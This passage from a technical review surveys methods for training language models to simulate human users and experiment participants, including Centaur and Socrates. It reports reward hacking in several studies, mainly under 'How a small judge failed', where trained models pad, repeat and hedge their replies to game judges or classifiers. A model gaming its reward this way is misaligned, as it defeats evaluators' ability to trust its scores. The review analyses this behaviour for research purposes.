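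Without reasoning, the task is ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning complicates it, since nobody recorded what the speakers were thinking. Gandhi and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning *z* as a hidden variable. The model samples a thought and then predicts the reply, so the probability of the real reply is an average over all the thoughts the model might have written. Training directly on the logarithm of this average is unstable, but Jensen's inequality supplies a lower bound, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

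$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right] = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the averages are over thoughts that the model samples. Suppose it has two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.02 after the other. The average probability is 0.11, and its logarithm is −2.21. Training tries to raise the average of the two logarithms, which is −2.76. The two values would be equal if both thoughts gave the reply the same probability.

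The gradient, which tells the training how to change the parameters, has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\left(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\right]$$

The first term fine-tunes the model on the real reply with a sampled thought in the context. The second term makes a thought more probable if the real reply's log-probability after it is above a baseline *b*, and less probable if it is below. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 thoughts for each context and used the group's average as the baseline. In the example, *b* is −2.76, so the better thought gets a weight of +1.15 and the worse one −1.15. The reward needs no judge because it comes from the real reply's probability.

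Training on the bound also discourages thoughts that commit to one guess about the speaker, even if the guesses come in the right proportions. In the town that votes 60% yes and 40% no, a model could first settle on a kind of voter ("she supports the tax") and then predict that voter's answer with 95% confidence. If it wrote the supporter's thought 61% of the time, its answers would come out 60/40 and its true loss would be the minimum of 0.673 nats. Its loss under the bound would be 1.46 nats, however, because the loss is about 3 nats whenever the thought doesn't match the voter. A model whose thoughts leave the question open has a loss of 0.673 nats by either measure.

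Gandhi and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning and with two versions of a judge reward. Two annotators also chose between each model's replies and the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which:

| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
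| Hidden reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

If these log-probabilities are averages per token, hidden reasoning lowered perplexity to 3.5, from 5.6 with fine-tuning. The improvement is substantial and may be larger than this, because a score computed from the bound is lower than the model's true log-likelihood.

The win rates don't separate the two methods, though. With 100 conversations, chance alone moves each figure by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the two figures differ by only 2.5. Gandhi and colleagues also point to dialogues about a sick child and a lost cat in which the reasoning model's reply made better social sense, but these are only examples. On their evidence, hidden reasoning clearly improves likelihood in one small model on one dataset, but it is unclear whether readers would notice the improvement.

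### How a small judge failed

The judge for the last two rows of the table was also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It compared each candidate with the real reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all of the real reply's information. During training, the scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. However, the real replies became less probable, and the annotators never chose the model's reply.

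This is a clear case of reward hacking. The replies became very long, repeated recent turns word for word, reaffirmed details that nobody had questioned and asked needless clarifying questions. Some offered several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. If the reward doesn't penalise additions, a reply that covers every possibility also covers the real one. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model then found other tricks.

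The reasoning version reached the highest judge scores and the lowest likelihood. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever the training rewards. Once the model has settled on one reply in its reasoning, it also gives the real reply a very low probability, even if a different line of reasoning would have led to it. This may explain some of the collapse in likelihood to −10.2.

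Gandhi and colleagues used a weak judge, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They had first compared judges with human ratings of 50 examples. Even Claude Opus 4.5 reached correlations of only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, so they dropped those two criteria and kept similarity and completeness, on which it exceeded 0.5. Opus 4.5 was too expensive for training, so they used the small Qwen judge, whose scores had a correlation above 0.5 with those of Opus 4.5. The small judge's scores could still be uncorrelated with human ratings, because two correlations of about 0.5 don't rule that out. The tricks also worked less well on Opus 4.5. The result is therefore strong evidence against this judge and this reward, but weaker evidence against judges in general.

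### Matching the state behind a reply

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that training a model to maximise the likelihood of real replies teaches it the wrong thing. The same person might express disagreement as "bad idea" or "not a good start", and a model that learns her wording may pick up her emojis and miss the disagreement. *HUMANLM* treats a reply as an expression of several underlying states, so a simulated reply should express exactly the same states as the real one.

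They sort these states into six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. Value and stance can differ. For example, someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. Communication covers how a person makes a point, such as by asking a question or giving evidence, but not their choice of words.

When a judge scores whole replies, the score doesn't show which parts were right. A reply with the correct emotion and the wrong stance can score as high as one with the correct stance and the wrong emotion. HumanLM therefore spends part of its training writing only the states on one randomly chosen dimension, such as "empathy toward victims", and a judge scores how well they fit the real reply. In the rest of its training, the model reasons about the states and writes a complete reply, which the judge also scores.

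The judge compares several candidates side by side. When it scored them one at a time, it could give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and the more informative "directly mock politicians with sarcasm". For complete replies, the judge also deducts points for unsupported or irrelevant additions, so covering every possibility raises the score less than it did in the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

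Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM, which they trained from Qwen3-8B, on their own benchmark, Humanual. It has about 216,000 responses from 26,000 people: comments on news videos, book reviews, opinions on strangers' personal conflicts, reactions to political blogs, messages to chatbots and business emails. Except for the chatbot messages, each person comes with a profile based on up to 20 earlier responses, and the test material is later than the training material. A judge scored how well each simulated response matched the key points of the real one, and these are the averages over the six collections as percentages:

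| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuning on real responses | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning with synthetic reasoning | 8.6 |
| Judge scores for whole responses | 10.3 |
| The same, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

All the scores are low, but the highest achievable score is unknown because nobody measured how well a person's second attempt would match their first. HumanLM beat the best alternative by 36% on book reviews but only 4% on chatbot messages. It also scored highest in 27 of 36 combinations of state dimension and collection, counting one tie, so training on states does seem to improve them.

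Plain fine-tuning came last, which seems to directly contradict Gandhi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that its responses had the right tone but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person. Some of the low score comes from the measure, because scoring how well each response matches the real one favours the most typical response over a faithful sample, as it did with the town's voters. Wu and colleagues did not report likelihood, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to poor simulation and how much to the penalty for sampling.

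HumanLM was also trained on nearly the same score that the benchmark reports. GPT-5 mini was the judge in training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge in testing. Gemini 3 Pro produced the same ranking on the political blogs. Using other judges reduces the risk that HumanLM learned one judge's quirks, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on the same criterion.

A study with 111 people provides more independent evidence. Each participant answered a few questions about themselves, wrote a response to a Reddit post and rated three simulated versions of that response. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, against 30.6% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 27.9% for the model trained on whole-response scores. Statistical tests favoured HumanLM over both (p = 0.028 and p = 0.003). The paper reports both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share of participants who found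 HumanLM's response at least mostly similar to their own, but only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of people out of 111. The participants did not see any responses from a fine-tuned model, so the study cannot show whether state matching works better than training on likelihood.

### Passing for the user

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, drop the comparison of content. Their method, Turing-RL, takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether an evaluator can tell it from a person. A judge sees a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies, one real and one simulated. It rates which reply the user wrote on a scale from 1 (surely the real one) to 7 (surely the simulated one). If *s* is this rating, the reward is

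$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The reward stops rising at a rating of 5 because Wang and colleagues had seen reward hacking in early trials, where the judge rated simulated replies as more human than the real ones. Training still favours replies that the judge finds slightly more convincing than the user's own, because a rating of 5 earns 0.67, while a rating of 4, at which the judge cannot tell the replies apart, earns 0.50.

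Wang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that likelihood and similarity rewards both train a model to match one reply, although the same person could have said many things. This objection is sound for similarity but not for likelihood. Each voter in the town gives only one answer, but a model trained by likelihood on many voters learns to predict the 60/40 split.

They started from Qwen3-8B and first fine-tuned it on real replies, with synthetic reasoning placed before each one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, as the judge and penalising replies that were too long or too short. They trained separate versions for conversations with chatbots and for Reddit discussions. The training data excluded the test users and, for Reddit, the test forums.

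For human evaluation, 360 people read a user's history and chose which of two replies the user had written. Each win rate in the table comes from 600 choices about 100 users:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | .49 | .41 |
| Similarity reward | .50 | .52 |
| Turing-RL | .57 | .50 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.05. On chat, Turing-RL beat fine-tuning (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat fine-tuning (p = 0.0095) and scored about the same as the similarity reward. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons requires p < 0.0125, and only the Reddit advantage over fine-tuning meets that threshold.

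Wang and colleagues' likelihood baseline was a weakened version of Gandhi and colleagues' method. They dropped the fine-tuning term of the gradient because training was more stable without it. The weakened version still rewarded better thoughts but did not directly train the model to predict the real reply after them. In the two-thought example, the model would learn to choose the thought that gives the reply a probability of 0.2, but it would not be directly trained to raise that probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this baseline below the other two trained models, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the human test. Their similarity baseline uses HumanLM's reward for whole responses but not its training on separate states. The experiment therefore supports Turing-RL against simplified versions of the competing methods.

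A win rate near .50 can also mean that the raters could not judge the replies. Sonnet 4.6 was usually better than the human majority at identifying the real reply. The raters also took longer over Reddit threads, which were harder to assess. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the human study as support for broad trends, particularly on Reddit.

### The cost of always sounding human

If the aim is to be indistinguishable from the user, the ideal win rate is .50. On chat, plain fine-tuning was already at .49, and Turing-RL moved further away, to .57. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain why such a result is a concern in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, where they discuss a GPT model that judges took for the human 70% of the time. Those judges could tell people from machines quite well but had the labels the wrong way round.

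A lack of variety can produce this result. Suppose that people write casually 60% of the time and formally 40% of the time, and that judges always find casual writing more human. A faithful simulator wins half of its comparisons. A simulator that always writes casually wins half of its comparisons with casual replies and all of those with formal ones, or 70% overall. It is the worse simulator, but judges who see one pair of replies at a time cannot discover this. We don't know whether this explains Turing-RL's .57, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the variety of its replies with that of real users' replies.

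Kang and colleagues prefer to avoid a reward where they can. They call a well-calibrated model of human text a persona mixture model, and argue that base models are the closest approximation available. A sample of someone's dialogue narrows down the speaker much further than a few demographic labels. The researchers compared seven pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions on Reddit threads, chatbot conversations and two sets of task-oriented dialogues.

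Base models assigned human replies roughly the same probability per token as their own samples, as expected if both came from the same distribution. Instruction-tuned models assigned a high probability to their own replies and a much lower one to human replies. On MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, base models reached 0.95 to 0.97 and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. In one travel-planning dialogue, the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The human and the base model returned the greeting, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

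MAUVE has two weaknesses as a test of simulation. It compares whole collections of replies, so shuffling the replies among the conversations would not change the score. It also relies on embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, which Kang and colleagues warn capture what someone says better than how they say it. Their other measures partly address these weaknesses. One tracks the sequence of conversational moves, such as a request followed by an answer. On this measure too, most of the base models were closer to people, though the Qwen2.5 ones were not.

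Base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the speaker wanted. To deal with this, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(c)} s(u, c)$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, 𝒰(*c*) is the set of candidates and *s* is the selector's score. The selector cannot rewrite the candidates, so every word comes from the base model. On sequences of three conversational moves, the tandem model's distance from human dialogue was 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for the larger base models and up to 0.389 for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

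Selection can still narrow the range of replies. If the selector picked a casual reply whenever one was available, choosing from eight candidates would raise the share of casual replies from 60% to 99.9%. In the experiments, the tandem model kept almost all of the base model's variety, so its selection evidently was not that heavily skewed. Kang and colleagues did not compare the tandem model with HumanLM or Turing-RL, or test it with human raters.

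### A classifier that keeps learning

For further improvement, Kang and colleagues recommend training against a classifier that sees both real and simulated replies and learns anew each time the simulator changes. This is the idea behind generative adversarial networks. When the classifier sees equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible one gives a reply *y* this probability of being real:

$$D(y) = \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p^*(y \mid x) + p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

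where *p\** is the human distribution and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the simulator's. If the simulated town always votes yes, a yes has a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, of being real, while a no is certainly real. The reward now favours no, and it keeps doing so until the simulator reaches 60/40, where both answers score 0.5. A judge with fixed preferences would go on rewarding yes.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained UserLM-2.0 by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way as the original UserLM, then applying reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for conveying more of the stated task, ending the conversation at the right point, and writing messages that a small classifier classified as real. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps on a mixture of recent and older simulations.

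They also replaced the classifier with a fixed one and with two kinds of LLM judge. To measure naturalness, they trained a new detector against each finished simulator, and also used a detector trained on all the simulators together and a commercial one, Pangram. A conversation passed if at least one of the three detectors rated it as more likely human than not.

| Naturalness reward | Average score from the simulator's own detector (%) | Conversations that passed (%) |
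|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 25.3 | 68.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with no naturalness reward | 6.6 | 42.0 |
| Fixed classifier | 0.8 | 11.3 |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Judge choosing between real and simulated | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Retrained classifier (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 71.8 |
| Real users | 96.4 | 100.0 |

With either judge, the simulator ended up less natural than with no naturalness reward. The fixed classifier did even worse. In early trials, the simulator learned to beat it within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Retraining the classifier evidently prevents the worst of this behaviour.

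Reinforcement learning raised the share of the task that the simulated user conveyed from 76% to 88%, but it did not make the simulator more natural than fine-tuning alone. UserLM-2.0's pass rate is slightly higher only because a conversation needs to fool just one detector to pass. Pangram's average score rose from 50.7 to 59.2, while the score from the simulator's own detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the shared detector's from 50.7 to 36.1.

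Gul and colleagues also tested a released version of HumanLM. Only 1.4% of its conversations passed, and half of its messages conveyed nothing about the task. But this version had learned to give opinions on Reddit, so its failure mainly shows that this skill does not transfer to simulating a chatbot user.

### Why the studies disagree about judges

The three studies that trained on a judge's view of whole replies differ in several ways at once:

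| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Fine-tuning on real replies first | No | No | Yes |
| Guard against padding | Filters and a length reward, with little success | Deduction for additions | Length penalty and capped reward |
| Main automatic measure | Likelihood | Similarity, scored by a judge | Indistinguishability, scored by a judge |

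The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues set β, the penalty for departing from the starting model in the previous section's formula, to 0.001. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 would eventually multiply a reply's odds by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before this, but it still concentrates the model on the replies that score best and makes the other things people say improbable. Likelihood drops immediately when this happens, but neither a judge that compares one reply at a time nor a human rater can detect it.

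The measure cannot explain all the results, because Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models also lost every comparison judged by human annotators. The small judge and unpenalised padding are more likely causes of that failure. Fine-tuning first probably helps by giving reinforcement learning a more human starting point, but HumanLM improved without this step, and judge rewards still did damage in Gul and colleagues' experiment, which included it.

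That experiment is also the hardest to reconcile with Turing-RL, because the judge it used to choose between real and simulated conversations closely resembles the Turing reward. One difference is that Wang and colleagues capped the reward and penalised unusual lengths. Another is that their raters saw single pairs, whereas a trained detector sees thousands of examples and can learn a simulator's habits, so it could well catch a simulator that fools the raters. Nobody has yet run such a detector on Turing-RL or shown UserLM-2.0's messages to a panel of raters, so this explanation is untested.

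Developers increasingly train on likelihood first and other rewards afterwards. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on the largest scale so far in *OdysSim*. They trained Qwen3 base models by next-token prediction on 21.4 million human interactions from 62 datasets, which lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on held-out human turns from 12.54 to 4.95. This stage alone raised the model's average score on their 23 simulation tasks from 26.9 to 41.1. Reinforcement learning on the separate tasks then helped most with role-play and conversation. Judge rewards led to reward hacking here too, which they reduced by adding detectors for the patterns they had found.

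How far training should go beyond likelihood depends on what the simulator is for. A simulated user who forgets half of the task is of little help in testing an assistant, so UserLM-2.0's better coverage of the task may well be worth some loss of naturalness. For estimating the share of a population that would give each reply, the studies here give no good reason to add a judge's reward, because none shows that it keeps those shares accurate.

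## Models trained on the records of experiments

The chat logs used to train UserLM do not record why someone wrote a message, so GPT-4o had to infer each user's intent afterwards. Experiments leave better records because the researcher decides what each participant sees, gives them a stated task and writes down every response. These records contain much of what a simulator needs to learn *p(y | x, u)*.

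### From a session to a training text

For a dataset called Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments by hand as plain text. As in Psych-201, each text is a transcript of one participant's whole session. Here is the start of one transcript, shortened and reworded from an example in Liu and Ding (2025), *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*:

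> You will plant trees in two gardens, North and South. The trees differ in leafiness and branchiness. Press I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and find out which kind grows best in each garden.
>
> North garden: a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1. You press **J** and get 0 points. Planting it would have earned you 50.

The model reads all of this, but its training loss depends only on the bold letter and the participant's later choices:

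$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid I, s_{1:t}, c_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1})$$

Here *I* stands for the instructions, and *s*, *c* and *r* are what the participant saw, chose and received on each of *T* trials. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens of text for every choice, so without this restriction the model would mostly learn to predict the experimenters' wording.

The formula also shows that the model predicts each choice given the participant's earlier choices. Much of the later dispute is about how heavily the model relies on them.

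### Centaur

Binz and colleagues trained their model, Centaur, on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model by Meta, and left its own parameters unchanged. Instead, they trained small additions called low-rank adapters. If *X* is the input to a layer and *W* its frozen weights, the adapted layer computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where α sets the strength of the adapter. *L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows, so they contain few numbers to train. The adapters came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

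The main comparison was with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular kinds of experiment. The table gives the average loss in nats, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
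| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices new participants made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It fit the data better than those models in all but one experiment.

Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fit one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. This put the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because Centaur could infer a new participant's habits from the earlier part of the transcript, while the cognitive models' parameters stayed fixed.

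The cognitive model's parameters for the three-option test came from a two-option experiment. Its loss of 0.98 is little better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly, so Centaur's advantage over it mainly shows that the cognitive model transferred badly. Centaur's improvement over Llama is better evidence that it learned something general. That evidence is weaker for logical reasoning, where the questions came from the US law school admission test. If the experiment kept that test's usual five options and recorded only the participants' choices, guessing evenly would have given a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

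In their 2026 study of post-training, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data. It fit them better than its base model did, by an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The rough 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.48, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. By comparison, instruction tuning reduced the fit of the models in that study by an average *d* of 0.11.

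### How much comes from earlier choices

People's choices often follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A formula based only on this repetition ignores the instructions, but its loss is 0.325 nats, which is lower than Centaur's average.

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They tested the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the input described no task, but in other tasks it did worse than those models when the choice history was removed.

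Liu and Ding ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had fit best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. They argue that if Centaur understood the task, its fit should fall to chance without the necessary information, and it should predict only J when told to always press J.

Centaur still fit people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false ones. When only the choices were left, it did so in two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

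The results support the claim about statistical cues, particularly the results where only the choices remained. They provide less evidence about understanding. When Liu and Ding removed the garden task's instructions, the transcript still described each tree and what planting it would have earned, so a reader could work out most of the task.

The order to press J is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcript still contained the real participant's choices. Once the participant presses I, they are clearly not following the order, so a good predictor should disregard it too. A fairer test would let Centaur make all the choices itself after reading the false instructions, so that no human choices contradict them.

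Centaur's fit was also significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it uses the rest of the transcript as well as the choice history. Liu and Ding measured the probability Centaur assigned to people's actual choices, correct or not, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur "continued to choose the correct answers" under the false instructions.

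Other evidence does suggest that Centaur handles instructions badly. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, found it unsuitable for evaluation because it often failed to follow the instructions on some items. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that it behaves wildly implausibly when given absurd instructions. This may be a side effect of the training data, since participants presumably did more or less what the experimenter asked, and such data doesn't show a model what people do when instructions make no sense.

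Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication. Their result on unseen Psych-201 tasks is the closest thing to a reply, although they did not present it as one (Zhu, one of the critics, is a co-author of that study). The result is evidence against the idea that Centaur only memorised its training experiments. It doesn't settle the argument about choice history, because a tendency to repeat earlier choices carries over from one experiment to the next. Settling that would require repeating the test on the new tasks with the earlier choices removed.

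Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof", though they had not refuted the broader programme. That seems right for claims about understanding, but using a participant's earlier choices is legitimate if the aim is only to predict the next one.

### Playing a whole session

A researcher who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone has no human choices to give the model, so the model has to generate the whole session, using its own earlier choices as the history.

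*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model that predicts people's choices well may still fail to simulate them. In a reversal-learning task, one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. People notice after a few trials and change their choice. A formula that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice will do quite well, missing mainly the trials on which the person switches. But if the formula is used to play the game, it never adapts to the swap.

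Centaur had some of this problem. Over 100 trials with a swap after the fiftieth, it shifted only weakly to the better option, and the size of the shift varied greatly between runs. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. The original Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but adapted more convincingly when it played by itself.

Centaur's training could explain this, because the history it was trained on always came from a person. When Centaur plays alone, a chance run of its own identical choices looks like the record of someone who never switches, so the most likely continuation is the same choice again. Namazova and colleagues did not test this. Their comparison data for the reversal task also came from a standard learning formula rather than people, although the pattern of switching after a reversal is well established.

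Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur to simulate whole sessions, with much better results. In the horizon task, participants have either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur scored about as many points as people did (54.12 on average, against 52.78) and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree. In another task, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real players do.

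Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and reached the opposite conclusion. Centaur's choices did not depend on the number of remaining choices the way people's did, and its share of optimal choices did not rise comparably over a session. Both papers could be right, because they measured different things. A simulator could explore the right amount on average without showing the effect the horizon task was designed to detect, which is more exploration when more choices remain.

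In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, participants have to discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur did clearly worse than people on this test. It stuck to an old rule more often than they did, and it also abandoned a correct rule more often. Given these results, Centaur is a better tool for predicting real participants' next choices than for replacing the participants.

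### Whether a good fit is a theory

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says they present Centaur itself as a candidate for such a theory, on the grounds that matching people's behaviour indicates a matching mechanism. Binz and colleagues' conclusion is more modest and leaves translating the model into a theory to future research.

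Comparisons with brain scans offer some evidence about mechanism. Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing a decision task. In a second comparison, with people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that Centaur lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought. For example, Psych-101 transcripts can run to about 32,000 tokens, and Centaur can consult any earlier trial word for word, which no participant can do. If it still predicts someone's forgetting, it has learned the pattern of forgetting from the data, but its own memory does not fail in the same way.

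*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur's processing does not obviously correspond to the time people take to think. It also points out that Binz and colleagues never gave their text versions of the experiments to people. The human data come from the original experiments, and nobody has checked whether people would behave the same way if they read the transcripts that Centaur read. The paper proposes running the text versions with human participants, which would be straightforward for many of the experiments.

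These objections to calling Centaur a theory are sound, but a predictor can help to build a theory without being one, and Binz and colleagues give an example. In an experiment they reanalysed, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

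The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In all of these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The rule was therefore not as strict as DeepSeek-R1 had suggested. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the two strategies.

They scored each version with the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The result is a short formula that a psychologist can read and test. This procedure uses Centaur only to identify which choices are predictable, so its mechanism need not resemble a person's.

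*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by using Centaur in place of human participants. AI agents designed experiments and developed theories from the choices of 25 simulated participants per experiment. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments they had held back, and report that such theories can generalise to people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also favours generating data this way, but only if researchers continually calibrate the simulator against new human data. That condition is essential because Centaur has trouble with whole sessions.

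### Socrates and 210 social science experiments

Psych-101 consists largely of long sessions of learning and decision-making. Social scientists more often show each person one version of a text and ask a few questions about it. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 such experiments, and the Socrates models, which were trained on it.

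The experiments come from a US programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. An AI agent wrote code to turn each study's files into text. For 210 of the 321 studies, the code ran without errors and produced some output, which counted as success. This is a low standard, so the dataset may contain mistakes that manual transcription, which was used for Psych-101, would have caught.

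Each training example for Socrates contains a demographic profile, the text or description shown to the participant, and one question. In one example, a 29-year-old, somewhat liberal woman reads about a student who will graduate from a private university without debt, then rates from 1 to 6 how likely she would be to recommend studying history. Socrates has to predict her rating. The prompt contains none of her other answers, so the model cannot use the shortcut that Centaur's critics describe.

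To score a group's predicted answers, Kolluri and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance by which one would have to move the predicted answers along the scale to obtain the real ones, with the full length of the scale set to 1. If every prediction on a seven-point scale is one point too high, the distance is one sixth, or 0.167. The researchers trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40:

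| Method | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 0.151 | 69.5 |

Socrates-Qwen-14B reduced the distance by 26% relative to Qwen2.5-14B, the model it started from. The paper calls Qwen2.5-14B the base model, though it was the instruction-tuned version.

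The 26% improvement also overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because without further training Qwen did no better than an even guess on this measure. Telling Qwen to reason before answering produced most of the improvement. Socrates was 9% better than Qwen with this prompt, and 6% better than GPT-4o with example answers. So fine-tuning helps on unseen studies, but a careful prompt can achieve much of the same gain.

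Individual accuracy, which here measures how close each predicted answer is to the real one, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The same conflict arose with the town's voters. GPT-4o's answers stayed near the middle of the scale, where they are rarely far wrong, while answers from the 8-billion-parameter version of Socrates varied almost exactly as widely as people's. A different training method, which contrasts answers from people with different demographics, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181.

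### New conditions and demographic bias

Results were much better when the training data included part of a study. Kolluri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three quarters of the conditions (the versions of the text that different participants saw) and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. It fell by 49% for new questions in a study that was part of the training data.

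The 71% doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of a new condition. The model had already learned how people in that study answered the same question under other conditions, and many treatments change answers only slightly. If a treatment raises the average answer on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.2, a model that predicts no change may be only 0.033 away from the real distribution, even though it has missed the whole effect. Social scientists run experiments mostly to measure such effects, and neither of the paper's two scores isolates them.

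Kolluri and colleagues also report that fine-tuning reduced demographic bias by 10.6%. They measured bias as the gap between the demographic groups the model predicts best and worst, averaged over attributes such as age and income. Predictions improved for every group they list, by 28.5% on average.

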